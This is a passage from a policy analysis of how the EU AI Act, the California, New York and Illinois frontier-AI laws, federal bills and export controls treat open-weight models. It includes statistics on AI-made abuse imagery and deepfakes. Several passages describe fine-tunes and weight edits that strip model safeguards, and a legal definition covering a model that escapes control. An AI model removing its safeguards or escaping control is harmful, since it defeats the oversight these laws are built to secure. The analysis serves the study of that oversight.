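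Taking down a site does not remove every trace of it. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament in late September 2026. Authorities had seized one of the sites, CFAKE, in June, but Google still returned results from it for ten members. The researchers found some link to sexual deepfakes for 50 members. Of these, 46 were women, about one in six of the women in the Parliament. These links include old search results and pages that merely used a politician's name to attract visitors. Eight members, all women, appeared in manipulated images that were still online.

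Shultz and colleagues blame the design of the European rules as well as weak enforcement. The rules apply only after the damage is done, and they depend on victims to find the images and complain. Their strictest duties apply to very large platforms, but most of the material is on small sites, often outside the EU. Shultz and colleagues want the new ban to cover the misuse of open-weight models explicitly.

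That ban has been in force for only a few days, so it has no record yet. National authorities must enforce it, but in late November 81 members of the European Parliament complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for doing so, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). The American removal duty is about six months old. Prosecutors can use the British offence only against people the police have identified, and the IWF reports that offenders keep many models on offline devices or share them through encrypted networks.

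### Before and after

The IWF's figures are the longest consistent series on this harm, and they mostly cover the period after the promises and before the laws.

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports containing realistic AI-made child abuse imagery | 193 | 491 | — |
| AI-made videos | 13 | 3,443 | — |
| AI-made still images | About 7,000 | 4,512 | 6,310 |
| British children's reports of suspected fake sexual images of themselves | — | 397 | 420 |

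The 2024 figure for still images is calculated from IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*, which gives a total of 15,036 images and videos for 2024 and 2025, 8,029 of them from 2025. That leaves 7,007 for 2024, nearly all still images. The two later figures come from Pandey (2026), *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, and the children's reports come from the CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026).

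The IWF found 40% more images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, an increase that news reports emphasised. However, 2025 was a low year for still images. The monthly rate in early 2026 was about 2.8 times the 2025 rate and about 1.8 times the 2024 rate.

Still images fell by about a third in 2025, the first full year after companies signed the child-safety principles, but this is weak evidence that the promises worked. Reports rose by 154% in the same year, and videos went from almost none to thousands. Offenders probably turned to video as the technology improved. The number of images also depends heavily on a few large finds, since an average report contained about 36 images or videos in 2024 and only 16 in 2025.

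The promises therefore did not stop the growth of AI-made abuse material, but they may have slowed it. To find out, researchers would need a comparison group, which the study of the White House commitments also lacked, and a way to tell which model had produced each image. The Oxford data come closest to meeting these needs. Among the popular models that Hawkins and colleagues checked, 29% of the Flux models depicted real people, compared with 7% of the Stable Diffusion models. Flux's developer, Black Forest Labs, had not signed the principles, whereas Stability AI had. But Flux was also newer and made better pictures, which is enough to explain its popularity with people who wanted realistic faces, and the principles concerned children in any case.

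The laws are even harder to judge. The latest IWF count ends in June 2026, about six weeks after the American removal duty began and five months before the European ban. If the numbers rise again in the second half of the year, that would be weak evidence of whether the laws work, because police and regulators have barely started to use them.

Better detection can also make abuse appear to increase. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which receives reports from American companies, recorded about 67,000 reports connected with generative AI in 2024 and more than a million in 2025. Most of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which had found suspected abuse images in material it had gathered for training. Amazon was keeping a promise it had made by signing the child-safety principles, under which companies agree to look for such images in their training data.

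By contrast, as AI-made images become more realistic, the AI figures will miss more of them because IWF analysts will mistake them for photographs. Analysts sometimes recognise an image as AI-made only because they know the child and know that the event never happened. The children's reports may instead overcount AI images, since they include images that someone may have altered with ordinary editing software.

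Several causes also changed at once, so no before-and-after comparison can separate their effects. Between April 2024 and the end of 2025, companies made two sets of promises, Black Forest Labs released Flux, a payment company dropped Civitai, Civitai banned models of real people, the United States passed a law, and AI-made video became convincing.

Even a perfect count would be hard to interpret because old copies of models are still in use. An image that the IWF finds in 2026 may come from a model released after careful testing or from one released before anyone had made a promise, and analysts often cannot tell which.

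## How European and American law treats open-weight models

The laws on sexual imagery each deal with one kind of harm. Lawmakers have also written rules that cover general-purpose models however people use them, and these rules put most of the duties on the developer. The European Union's AI Act partly exempts open models. The laws in California, New York and Illinois have no comparable exemption, but they apply only to the largest models, so they don't cover most open ones.

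### The AI Act's exemption

The AI Act calls a company that puts a model on the European market its provider. Since 2 August 2025, the provider of a new general-purpose model has had four main duties:

1. Keep technical documentation that regulators can ask to see.
2. Give documentation to companies that build the model into their own products.
3. Adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
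4. Publish a summary of the content it used for training.

Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties. To qualify, a provider must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. According to the Act's preamble, the exemption exists because open models can contribute to research, innovation and economic growth, and because a provider that publishes this much is already fairly transparent. The copyright policy and the training summary remain compulsory because weights reveal little about the training data.

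The open-source exemption in the EU's AI Act depends on a model's licence as well as on whether its weights are public. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 exclude models whose licences forbid commercial use or require a separate agreement for products with very many users. Meta's licence for Llama requires such an agreement. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 has a similar condition, so that model probably doesn't qualify either. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 under the MIT licence, which has neither restriction.

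The exemption ends when a model poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause. The Act presumes this risk if training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A provider can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold that it considers equally capable. Providers of models with systemic risk must test them, including by attacking them, and reduce the systemic risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and tampering. These duties apply to open and closed models alike, because publishing a model's documentation does not reduce the harm it could cause.

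A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that a model will reach it. According to the preamble, early notice is especially important for a planned open release because complying may be harder after the model is published. None of the main voluntary commitments states this problem so directly.

### Which open models reach the thresholds

A model's training compute is roughly six operations times the number of parameters it uses for each token times the number of tokens in its training data. The developers of two well-known open-weight models published both figures.

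| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated compute | Above 10^25 (EU)? | Above 10^26 (US states)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No |

Training DeepSeek V3, the base model for the highly capable R1, took about a third of the compute that triggers the European presumption and about a thirtieth of the threshold in the American state laws.

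A compute threshold is useful because developers can estimate compute before training starts, whereas nobody knows exactly what a model can do until it exists. But developers keep getting more capability from the same compute, so models below a fixed threshold become more capable over time. The Commission can correct for this by designating such models, preferably before their open release.

### The code of practice

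The EU's code of practice has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to models with systemic risk. If a company signs the code, the Commission focuses on whether the company follows it. A company that doesn't sign must show another way that it complies with the Act, and can expect more questions.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among the first signatories of the code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign any of it, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. No leading Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

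This looks like the same gap in coverage that weakened the purely voluntary commitments, but Meta still has every duty that the Act imposes.

Özcan and colleagues explain that the code encourages developers to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation, and telling people who build on the model about its risks, because a company cannot easily monitor misuse after publishing the weights. The safety chapter also calls for safeguards that can withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, and for companies to consider their release plans when choosing them. A company that follows this properly cannot rely on refusals alone when it plans to publish the weights. The code thus comes closer to requiring a worst-case test than the White House, Seoul or Joint commitments do, though companies still decide how much risk is acceptable.

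An open release can reduce other companies' security duties under the code. A signatory does not have to meet the code's security commitment for a model that is less capable than one people can already download. This exemption makes sense because a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model. But each more capable open release also extends the exemption to more capable models at other companies.

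The EU AI Act's duty to report serious incidents is limited by a narrow definition. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* applies that definition to an incident involving Hugging Face and concludes that there would be no duty to report it. The platform was not critical infrastructure in the legal sense, and there was no public sign of a sufficiently serious violation of rights. The remaining ground, "serious harm to property", appears to cover only physical objects. The Commission has recognised that the definition, written for AI systems, suits models badly, and has used its guidelines to work around the problem for cybersecurity.

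An open-weight developer may not learn of an attack unless the police, a victim or a journalist identifies the model the attacker used.

### When someone else alters the model

Thousands of people modify open-weight models, so regulators must decide when someone who does so takes on a provider's duties. Under the European Commission's guidelines, this happens when the modification uses more than one-third of the compute used to train the original model.

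Suppose a developer trained a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The line is then:

1/3 × 3 × 10^25 = 10^25 FLOP

Someone who strips the model's safeguards with a fine-tune of 10^21 FLOP does not become a provider of the altered model. The fine-tune uses about 0.003% of the original training compute, a ten-thousandth of the amount needed to become one. If the person cannot find out how much compute the original took, the guidelines instead set that amount at a third of the systemic-risk threshold, about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is still more than 3,000 times what the fine-tune used.

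The rule rightly protects businesses such as a factory that adapts a model to spot faulty screens, which might otherwise need the same paperwork as a leading AI company. But compute measures how much training someone has added, and some popular techniques for removing safeguards edit the weights directly and need hardly any training. Almost all of the 3,471 altered models that 10a Labs found on Hugging Face must be far below the rule's compute threshold.

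Lowering the compute threshold would not help much. A threshold low enough to cover a 10^21 FLOP fine-tune would also cover much harmless work, and it would still miss techniques that need almost no compute. A rule based on purpose, like the British offence on image generators, better distinguishes fraudsters from legitimate businesses, but it requires proof of that purpose. Makers of altered models can still be liable under other laws, including the new European ban on systems that make sexual images of people without their consent.

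The Act therefore deals with alterations that take little compute mainly through the original provider, and only if the original model poses systemic risk. For models below the threshold, it requires neither the original provider nor the person who alters the model to test the altered version's capabilities.

### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The AI Act delayed the Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, a year after their duties began. The fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission can also demand information, evaluate models, and order a provider to reduce a risk. If necessary, it can order the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

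A recall order could end European access to a closed model. The same order for an open-weight model could only make the company take down the official copy, which would reduce casual downloads.

Providers have more time to bring older models into compliance. The deadline is 2 August 2027 for models put on the market before 2 August 2025, including Llama 3.1 and the early versions of R1. When the Commission proposed the regulation that amended the AI Act in 2026, it sought to delay duties for high-risk systems but did not propose changing these dates for general-purpose models.

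### California, New York and Illinois

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which it later overhauled to resemble California's law. Illinois became the third state with such a law in early July 2026, when its governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act.

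All three laws cover "frontier models", those trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the European threshold. The heaviest duties apply only to "large frontier developers", those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares the three laws in detail.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois Act |
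|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 |
| Published safety framework | Large developers | Large developers | Large developers |
| Report with each new model | All frontier developers | All frontier developers | All frontier developers |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if there is imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
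| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The framework explains how a developer identifies and reduces "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. In that incident, the model must help with weapons of mass destruction, commit a serious crime such as a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or escape control. The definition excludes a fraudster who uses a downloaded model to cheat a few hundred people. It very probably also excludes a hacker who closely directs a model's attack, because the model is then under meaningful human supervision.

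The laws turn the voluntary promise to publish a safety framework into a legal duty. Six companies missed the Seoul deadline for publishing one and faced no legal consequences. Under the Illinois Act, a large developer must publish a framework, follow it and avoid materially misleading statements about it. If the developer changes the framework significantly, it must publish the new version and explain the change within 30 days. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that compulsory transparency is the right place to start because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. The developer still sets its own risk thresholds and may change them.

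The Illinois audit addresses one of the main weaknesses of the voluntary commitments. The auditor and the developer cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. But the auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, not whether a model is safe to publish.

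### How the state laws apply to published weights

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in its engrossed form (the version before final passage), defines "deploy" as making a model available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Publishing weights does this, so a developer must review its risk assessment when deciding whether to publish. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the Illinois definitions closely follow those of California and New York, so open releases very probably count as deployment there too.

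Other parts of the Illinois text work less well for open models:

- **Weight security.** The framework must cover the protection of "unreleased" weights, which is the same limit as in the White House commitments of 2023.
- **Timing.** A developer may publish its report at the same moment as the model. People who find a mistake in the report of a closed model can press the company to fix it, but with an open model the files are already out.
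- **Research access.** Providing a model mainly for research or evaluation does not count as deployment. A developer that published weights under a research-only licence might try to use this exception, although such licences are hard to enforce.
- **Incidents.** The deadline starts when the developer has good reason to believe that an incident has occurred. A company that cannot monitor its model may never reach that point.

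A developer can ignore the danger of information that is already publicly available in a similar form, but only if it is available from a source other than a foundation model. The developer therefore cannot excuse dangerous answers by pointing out that a rival's open model gives the same ones. This is a stricter test than the one used in much of the debate about marginal risk.

The Illinois text is less clear about people who alter a model. The 10^26 total includes both the original training and any fine-tuning. On a literal reading, a cheap alteration of a frontier model could therefore produce another frontier model. But a "frontier developer" is someone who trains such a model using that much computing power, which more naturally excludes a person who has spent a few hundred dollars. Even on the stricter reading, that person would mostly have to publish a basic report and disclose critical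 incidents. The framework and audit requirements apply only to companies with large revenues.

Most open models are too small for these details to matter. OpenAI reported that it trained gpt-oss-120b for 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. At about 10^15 operations per second, that is less than 10^25 FLOP. OpenAI could therefore have published gpt-oss without filing any report under these laws, and its worst-case test would still have been voluntary.

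The state penalties are also small for the companies that the laws cover. A first violation carries a fine of at most $1 million, or 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company classed as large. A company with worldwide turnover of €100 billion could face a European fine of €3 billion, roughly 3,000 times as much. The state penalties may still matter if companies fear a public finding that they misled people about safety.

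### How open-source developers changed Californian bills

SB 53 replaced a much stronger proposal. In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred the release of a very large model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would also have required developers to be able to shut their models down. Open-source developers objected that nobody can shut down a copy on someone else's computer. Legislators changed the bill so that the shutdown duty applied only to copies under the developer's control. They also made people who spent at least $10 million on fine-tuning responsible for the resulting model.

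These changes did not satisfy all the critics. The Stanford researcher Fei-Fei Li wrote that the bill would "devastate the open-source community". Newsom vetoed it that September, but his stated objection was that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could miss smaller ones that were just as dangerous. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes the later bill as much narrower than SB 1047.

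New York, like California, considered a rule that could have prevented a dangerous open release but enacted one that requires developers to explain their decisions. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited large developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law follows California's transparency model instead.

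Open-source developers won a clearer victory over a law unrelated to dangerous models. California's Digital Age Assurance Act of 2025 requires the makers of operating systems to ask for users' ages and pass an age range on to apps. *Supporting Openness & Safety* (Slater, 2026) explains that this suited Apple and Microsoft but did not suit many versions of Linux, the open-source operating system, because volunteers maintain some of them and there may be no central user accounts. The law also seemed to make people responsible for age checks if they had only contributed code that someone else built into a product.

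After open-source organisations, developers and users protested, legislators revised the law. The new text does not treat people who distribute an operating system as its providers if the licence lets others copy, share and modify it. It also clarifies that the law applies to finished products, not their components. Colorado adopted a similar approach.

Slater concludes from the episode that open software should not be exempt from regulation, but that duties should depend on what a person knows and controls. He also notes that getting such changes takes technical and legal expertise, which large companies can pay for but volunteer projects often cannot.

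### The federal proposals of 2026

Congress has passed no comparable law, but members and companies made several proposals in 2026. The proposals differ mainly in who may stop a release and what happens to the state laws.

| Proposal | Stage | Power over releases | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June | House discussion draft | Developers plan for risks before release | Overrides laws on model development for three years |
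| Senate draft, September | Under negotiation | Government could block unsafe models | Overrides state AI laws |
| Anthropic's draft, October | Leaked; company promised changes | Critics say it would make blocking harder | Could forestall stronger rules, according to a critic |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | House bill | Government could block dangerous models, without binding federal safety standards | Leaves stronger laws in place |
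| MONITOR Act | Senate bill | Developers need approval before release | Leaves stronger laws in place |
| SAFE AI Act, December | House discussion draft | Government could block models and issue emergency orders | Leaves stronger laws in place |

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published the Great American AI Act on 4 June. According to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), the 269-page draft would require large developers to write and carry out plans to manage risks before they release new models. It would also give CAISI, the federal centre that tests AI models, $100 million a year for three years. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* adds that licensed outside organisations would check whether companies followed their own frameworks and took adequate precautions.

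The draft would have done less for open-weight models in particular. The *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office lists "model weight" and "substantial modification" among the bill's defined terms, but no separate category for open-weight models. The American Action Forum mentions studies of weight security and help for maintainers of critical open-source software. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the bill's three-year override could have displaced all three state frontier laws. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group said the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

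Obernolte and Trahan also led the FRONTIER Act, which *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) identifies as H.R. 9925. Trahan has since revised it without Obernolte as a formal sponsor.

In September, Senate negotiators went further. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Reuters report on their draft, which combined a power to block models with a legal duty of care for AI companies. A duty of care usually requires a company to take reasonable steps to avoid foreseeable harm. An open-weight developer's liability would depend largely on whether a court considered it foreseeable that someone would remove the model's safeguards. Such removal is plainly foreseeable, but courts may still hold that the actions of the person who removed them relieve the developer of responsibility.

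A draft AI safety bill that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers leaked in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent. Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Companies that ask for regulation also have interests in what it contains. Anthropic might gain from strict rules on open release because it publishes no open weights.

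The SAFE AI Act is the most demanding proposal so far. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on 19 November and the draft text on 2 December. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs promises civil penalties, emergency powers against models that pose a serious and immediate danger, and "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states. She says Americans' safety should never depend on a company's promise. Maloy, the only Republican of the three, emphasises clear rules and outside checks.

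Under the draft described in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), government evaluators inside the companies would test models before a company used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. MONITOR and the revised FRONTIER Act would instead leave the testing to independent organisations.

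Hashim and colleagues do not discuss open weights, but the power to block a release is particularly important for open-weight models, because an emergency order after publication would come too late for copies already downloaded. The liability rule seems better suited to a model that misbehaves on its own than to one that follows a criminal's instructions.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's provisions would take effect only after 18 months. The leading open models trail closed ones in cyberattack capability by an estimated four to seven months, less than half that delay. An open model could therefore match the closed models of December 2026 and be published well before the main tests became compulsory. The emergency power would apply almost at once and could cover part of this period, if officials knew enough about an unreleased model to use it. Until Congress acts, federal testing remains voluntary,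 under a framework that *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) says was still unpublished in October.

### Should open models be exempt?

David Atkinson, who teaches at the University of Texas and was previously a lawyer for the open-model developer Ai2, thinks models should not be legally exempt just because they are open. In *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt* (2025), he accepts that open models are valuable for research. Researchers can study a local copy that the developer cannot change or withdraw during an experiment. They can also keep test questions secret, adapt the model cheaply and examine its inner workings.

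He denies that these benefits justify different legal treatment. Copying protected works, violating privacy and breaking contracts are no more lawful when the developer gives the result away. Most users of open models are probably not researchers, and a developer that cared only about research could choose a non-commercial licence. He also doubts that transparency would cure AI's problems, since most people use electricity and cars without understanding how they work.

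Atkinson would allow one narrow safe harbour, for institutions that meet four conditions:

1. They are non-profit.
2. They mainly do scientific research and do not develop products.
3. They release their work only for non-commercial use, under licences that require people to share later versions on the same terms.
4. They give access only to verified researchers at non-profit universities, or people working under their direction, for scholarship and teaching.

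The last condition rules out open-weight models, since anyone can download them. The third condition conflicts with the Open Source Initiative's definition, which requires permission to use a system for any purpose. His proposal therefore exempts controlled scientific access but not open release.

Legislators have given different reasons for lighter treatment. The EU emphasised research, growth and the transparency that openness already provides. California's legislators accepted that volunteers could not run a central age check. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, reflects both concerns. As Slater explains, it largely excludes open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, and gives some organisations that support such software lighter duties.

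Competition with China has become another argument for protecting open weights. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a legal safe harbour for them, as Chinese models have become the default choice for developers worldwide. By September, more than 250 organisations had signed the industry letter defending open weights, according to Slater. Masnick reports that OpenAI and Google were absent at first but joined within days. The signatories asked for targeted measures against real risks instead of sweeping restrictions.

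Much of this disagreement disappears if one separates duties before release from duties after it. Atkinson is most persuasive about the duties before release. A developer that plans to publish its weights fully controls its training data, tests and documentation, so openness makes these duties no harder to meet. On this view, the European exemption is slightly odd, because it excuses open developers from documents that they could write as easily as anyone else. The exemption is reasonable for a small research group, for which paperwork is a real burden, but makes less sense for a large company that publishes models to support its other business.

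Slater is most persuasive about the period after release. A duty to monitor every user or switch off every copy would amount to a ban on open release. Legislators who want such a ban for some models should propose it explicitly and defend it.

But unlike a volunteer who maintains Linux, who never had a central system of accounts, an AI developer had complete control over its model and chose to give it up. If the law excuses the developer from every duty that this choice has made impossible, companies can reduce their obligations by publishing more dangerous models. Stricter duties before release would remove that advantage. The law could require a developer that will not be able to monitor or correct its model to test it without its safeguards and leave a larger margin of safety. The European code moves in this direction, while the state laws leave the matter to each company's framework.

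Atkinson's article is a limited guide to this question because its legal analysis mainly concerns copyright, privacy and contracts, where the wrong has usually happened by the time a developer publishes a model. With cyberattacks and biological weapons, someone else causes the harm after publication.

### Enforcement so far

| Law or proposal | Treatment of open weights | Can the government stop a release? | Longest possible enforcement record by 5 December 2026 |
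|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, ordinary general-purpose models | Exempt from two of four main duties if the licence is free enough | Yes, in serious cases | Four months of power to fine |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | No exemption | Yes | Four months of power to fine |
| California SB 53 | No general exemption; most open models are too small | No | Eleven months |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | No | None; in force from January 2027 |
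| Illinois Act | No exemption in the engrossed text; publishing weights counts as deployment | No | None; in force from January 2027 |
| Federal bills | No special rules in the published summaries | Yes, under several of them | None; Congress has passed none of them |

There is almost no evidence of how well these laws work when regulators enforce them. California's SB 53 has the longest record, but its implementation is still at an early stage. More than a year after Newsom signed the law, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) was advising California on basic matters such as which companies to cover, how detailed the frameworks should be, and how to sort incident reports. The report describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policies.

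The best sign that these laws have an effect is that the Future of Life Institute noticed fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached. This suggests that binding rules can change what companies write, but no regulator has yet shown that these laws can keep a dangerous model's weights from being published.

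## What binding rules cannot reach and what they cost

Unlike any voluntary commitment so far, a statute can forbid a dangerous release, fine a company that skips its tests, and bind a developer that would never have signed anything. Law therefore has a clear advantage in addressing release and securing compliance, provided that legislators write the right duty and regulators enforce it. Its advantage is much smaller in covering the developers who matter and in acting on copies already released.

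### Where enforcement runs out

The AI Act applies to any company that puts a model on the European market, including one based in Beijing. But regulators would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no offices or bank accounts in Europe. The United States has considered using its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that companies may not supply with American goods without a licence. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that an interagency panel approved adding these firms, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that the government had taken no such action against Chinese open-weight developers by mid-October. A listing would hurt a company that needs American chips or software, but it would not retrieve weights the company had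 already released.

Most new laws cannot reach copies that people have already downloaded. Britain has made it a crime to possess an image generator built to make child abuse material, which works because such a tool has no lawful purpose. A general model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro has thousands of lawful uses. To enforce a ban on possessing it, a government would have to search private computers for a file that many law-abiding businesses also hold. Attackers can therefore count on having at least the abilities of the models already in circulation, and law can only influence what developers add to those abilities.

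Anonymous makers of altered models are hard to punish because someone has to identify them first. A court can order a hosting platform to hand over account records, but the uploader may have given a false name or live abroad. The original developer's licence also offers limited protection. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) argues that weights may fall outside copyright because no human directly writes them. If so, a licence is at best a contract, and someone who gets the file from a third party may never have agreed to it. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the standard open-source licences cannot forbid particular kinds of use.

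Proving who caused a harm takes time. Suppose criminals use an altered model to write software that shuts down a hospital, and the hospital sues the original developer for negligence. It would probably have to show that the criminals used this model, that the developer should have foreseen the alteration, and that the attack would not have happened without the model. The provider of a closed service might have records showing that its model was used, but any records from a downloaded copy are on the criminals' own machines. Even if the hospital identifies the model, the developer can reply that another open model would have worked as well. The case could last for years, and the leading open model changes every few months.

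A duty to test before release avoids most of this difficulty. The regulator has to prove only that a company released a model without testing it, and can do so from the company's own records.

### Export controls

Export controls restrict what people may send across a border or give to foreign nationals. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to deny its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to all foreign nationals, including those it employed. The order was an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a licence, as the Harvard Law Review explains. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

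The government lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to more safeguards. In *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, Cody (2026) sees the reversal as a sign that such restrictions are hard to sustain while similar capabilities are available elsewhere. The legal basis is also uncertain, because a company may not be exporting anything when its model answers a prompt from abroad.

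An order like this would be useless against a model that people have already downloaded. Tech Policy Press notes that the American licensing rule for model weights has so far not applied to open-weight models, because nobody can contain their distribution after publication. The Commerce Department is not currently enforcing that rule. A government could require a licence before publication, but a developer that had to keep the weights from certain foreigners would need to check everyone who downloaded them. Just Security argues that such checks would destroy the core of open access and do little about misuse at home.

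Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work, "but only at the right chokepoints". Computing power is the most obvious one, because advanced chips are expensive physical objects that few companies can make. Chinese companies could get round limits on buying these chips by renting them in other countries. An American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop this. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a data centre needs a licence for advanced chips if it uses them to provide "significant" computing power to companies that are based in China or have a parent company there. The rule also requires licences for many shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that buyers there will pass the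 chips on.

Chip controls affect how quickly a developer can train a model, but they don't directly affect whether it releases the weights. They may even encourage release, because a developer short of chips, as Moonshot was, can let other companies run its model. In *America Needs a New Theory of Technological Power*, Schiffer (2026) doubts that export controls can still determine who leads in AI. The controls may still widen the gap between the best closed models and the best Chinese open ones, which would give defenders more time.

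China's own export controls could reach the developers that Western law cannot. Reuters reported in July that China's Commerce Ministry had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about curbing overseas access. CNAS (2026), the think tank behind *Red Lines*, says the options went as far as barring public release. But according to the Atlantic Council, President Xi Jinping urged other countries later that month to seize the "historic opportunity" of open-source AI.

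The draft controls that the ministry published on 16 October are a compromise. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that they cover 23 AI technologies but leave out access through APIs, websites and apps. They would simplify licensing for open-source exports and exempt technology that is already public. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) indicates that the leading models are a main target. Even a simplified licence could give Beijing a say before a top developer publishes its weights. The ministry also listed AI that writes malicious software by itself among its concerns, so its aims partly overlap with those of Western governments. Public consultation on the draft closed on 15 November.

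### What a ban would involve

*Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) examines what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether a government could implement one. The answer depends on which activity the government bans.

| Banned activity | Who would probably obey | What would continue |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing weights | Domestic developers | Foreign releases and use of existing copies |
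| Using foreign open models | Businesses and public bodies | Private and criminal use |
| Hosting or sharing weights | Domestic platforms and cloud companies | Foreign platforms and direct file sharing |

In July 2026, American officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open models. Such a ban would mainly restrict people who pose little danger, since criminals would ignore it. Brookings compares it to American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which raised prices at home, and warns that bans invite retaliation and reduce the incentive to innovate.

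To ban foreign models, lawmakers would also have to define "foreign." Developers in many countries build on Alibaba's Qwen models. If an American company retrains one on its own data, a strict definition would outlaw an American product, while a lenient one would let people keep using Chinese weights under another name.

Narrower bans are easier to enforce. A government knows what software it buys, so it can keep Chinese models out of its own offices. Zhou lists procurement bans among the measures the United States is using instead of a general prohibition.

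### Whether publishing weights is protected speech

In the United States, a law against publishing weights may also conflict with the First Amendment's protection of speech. The courts have not settled whether weights are speech. The Center for Democracy and Technology, Mozilla and others warned the Commerce Department that export controls on publishing weights might be unconstitutional and hinder scientific dialogue. They relied on court decisions that treat source code as speech. Lawfare, a legal publication, responded by arguing against any general right to publish weights.

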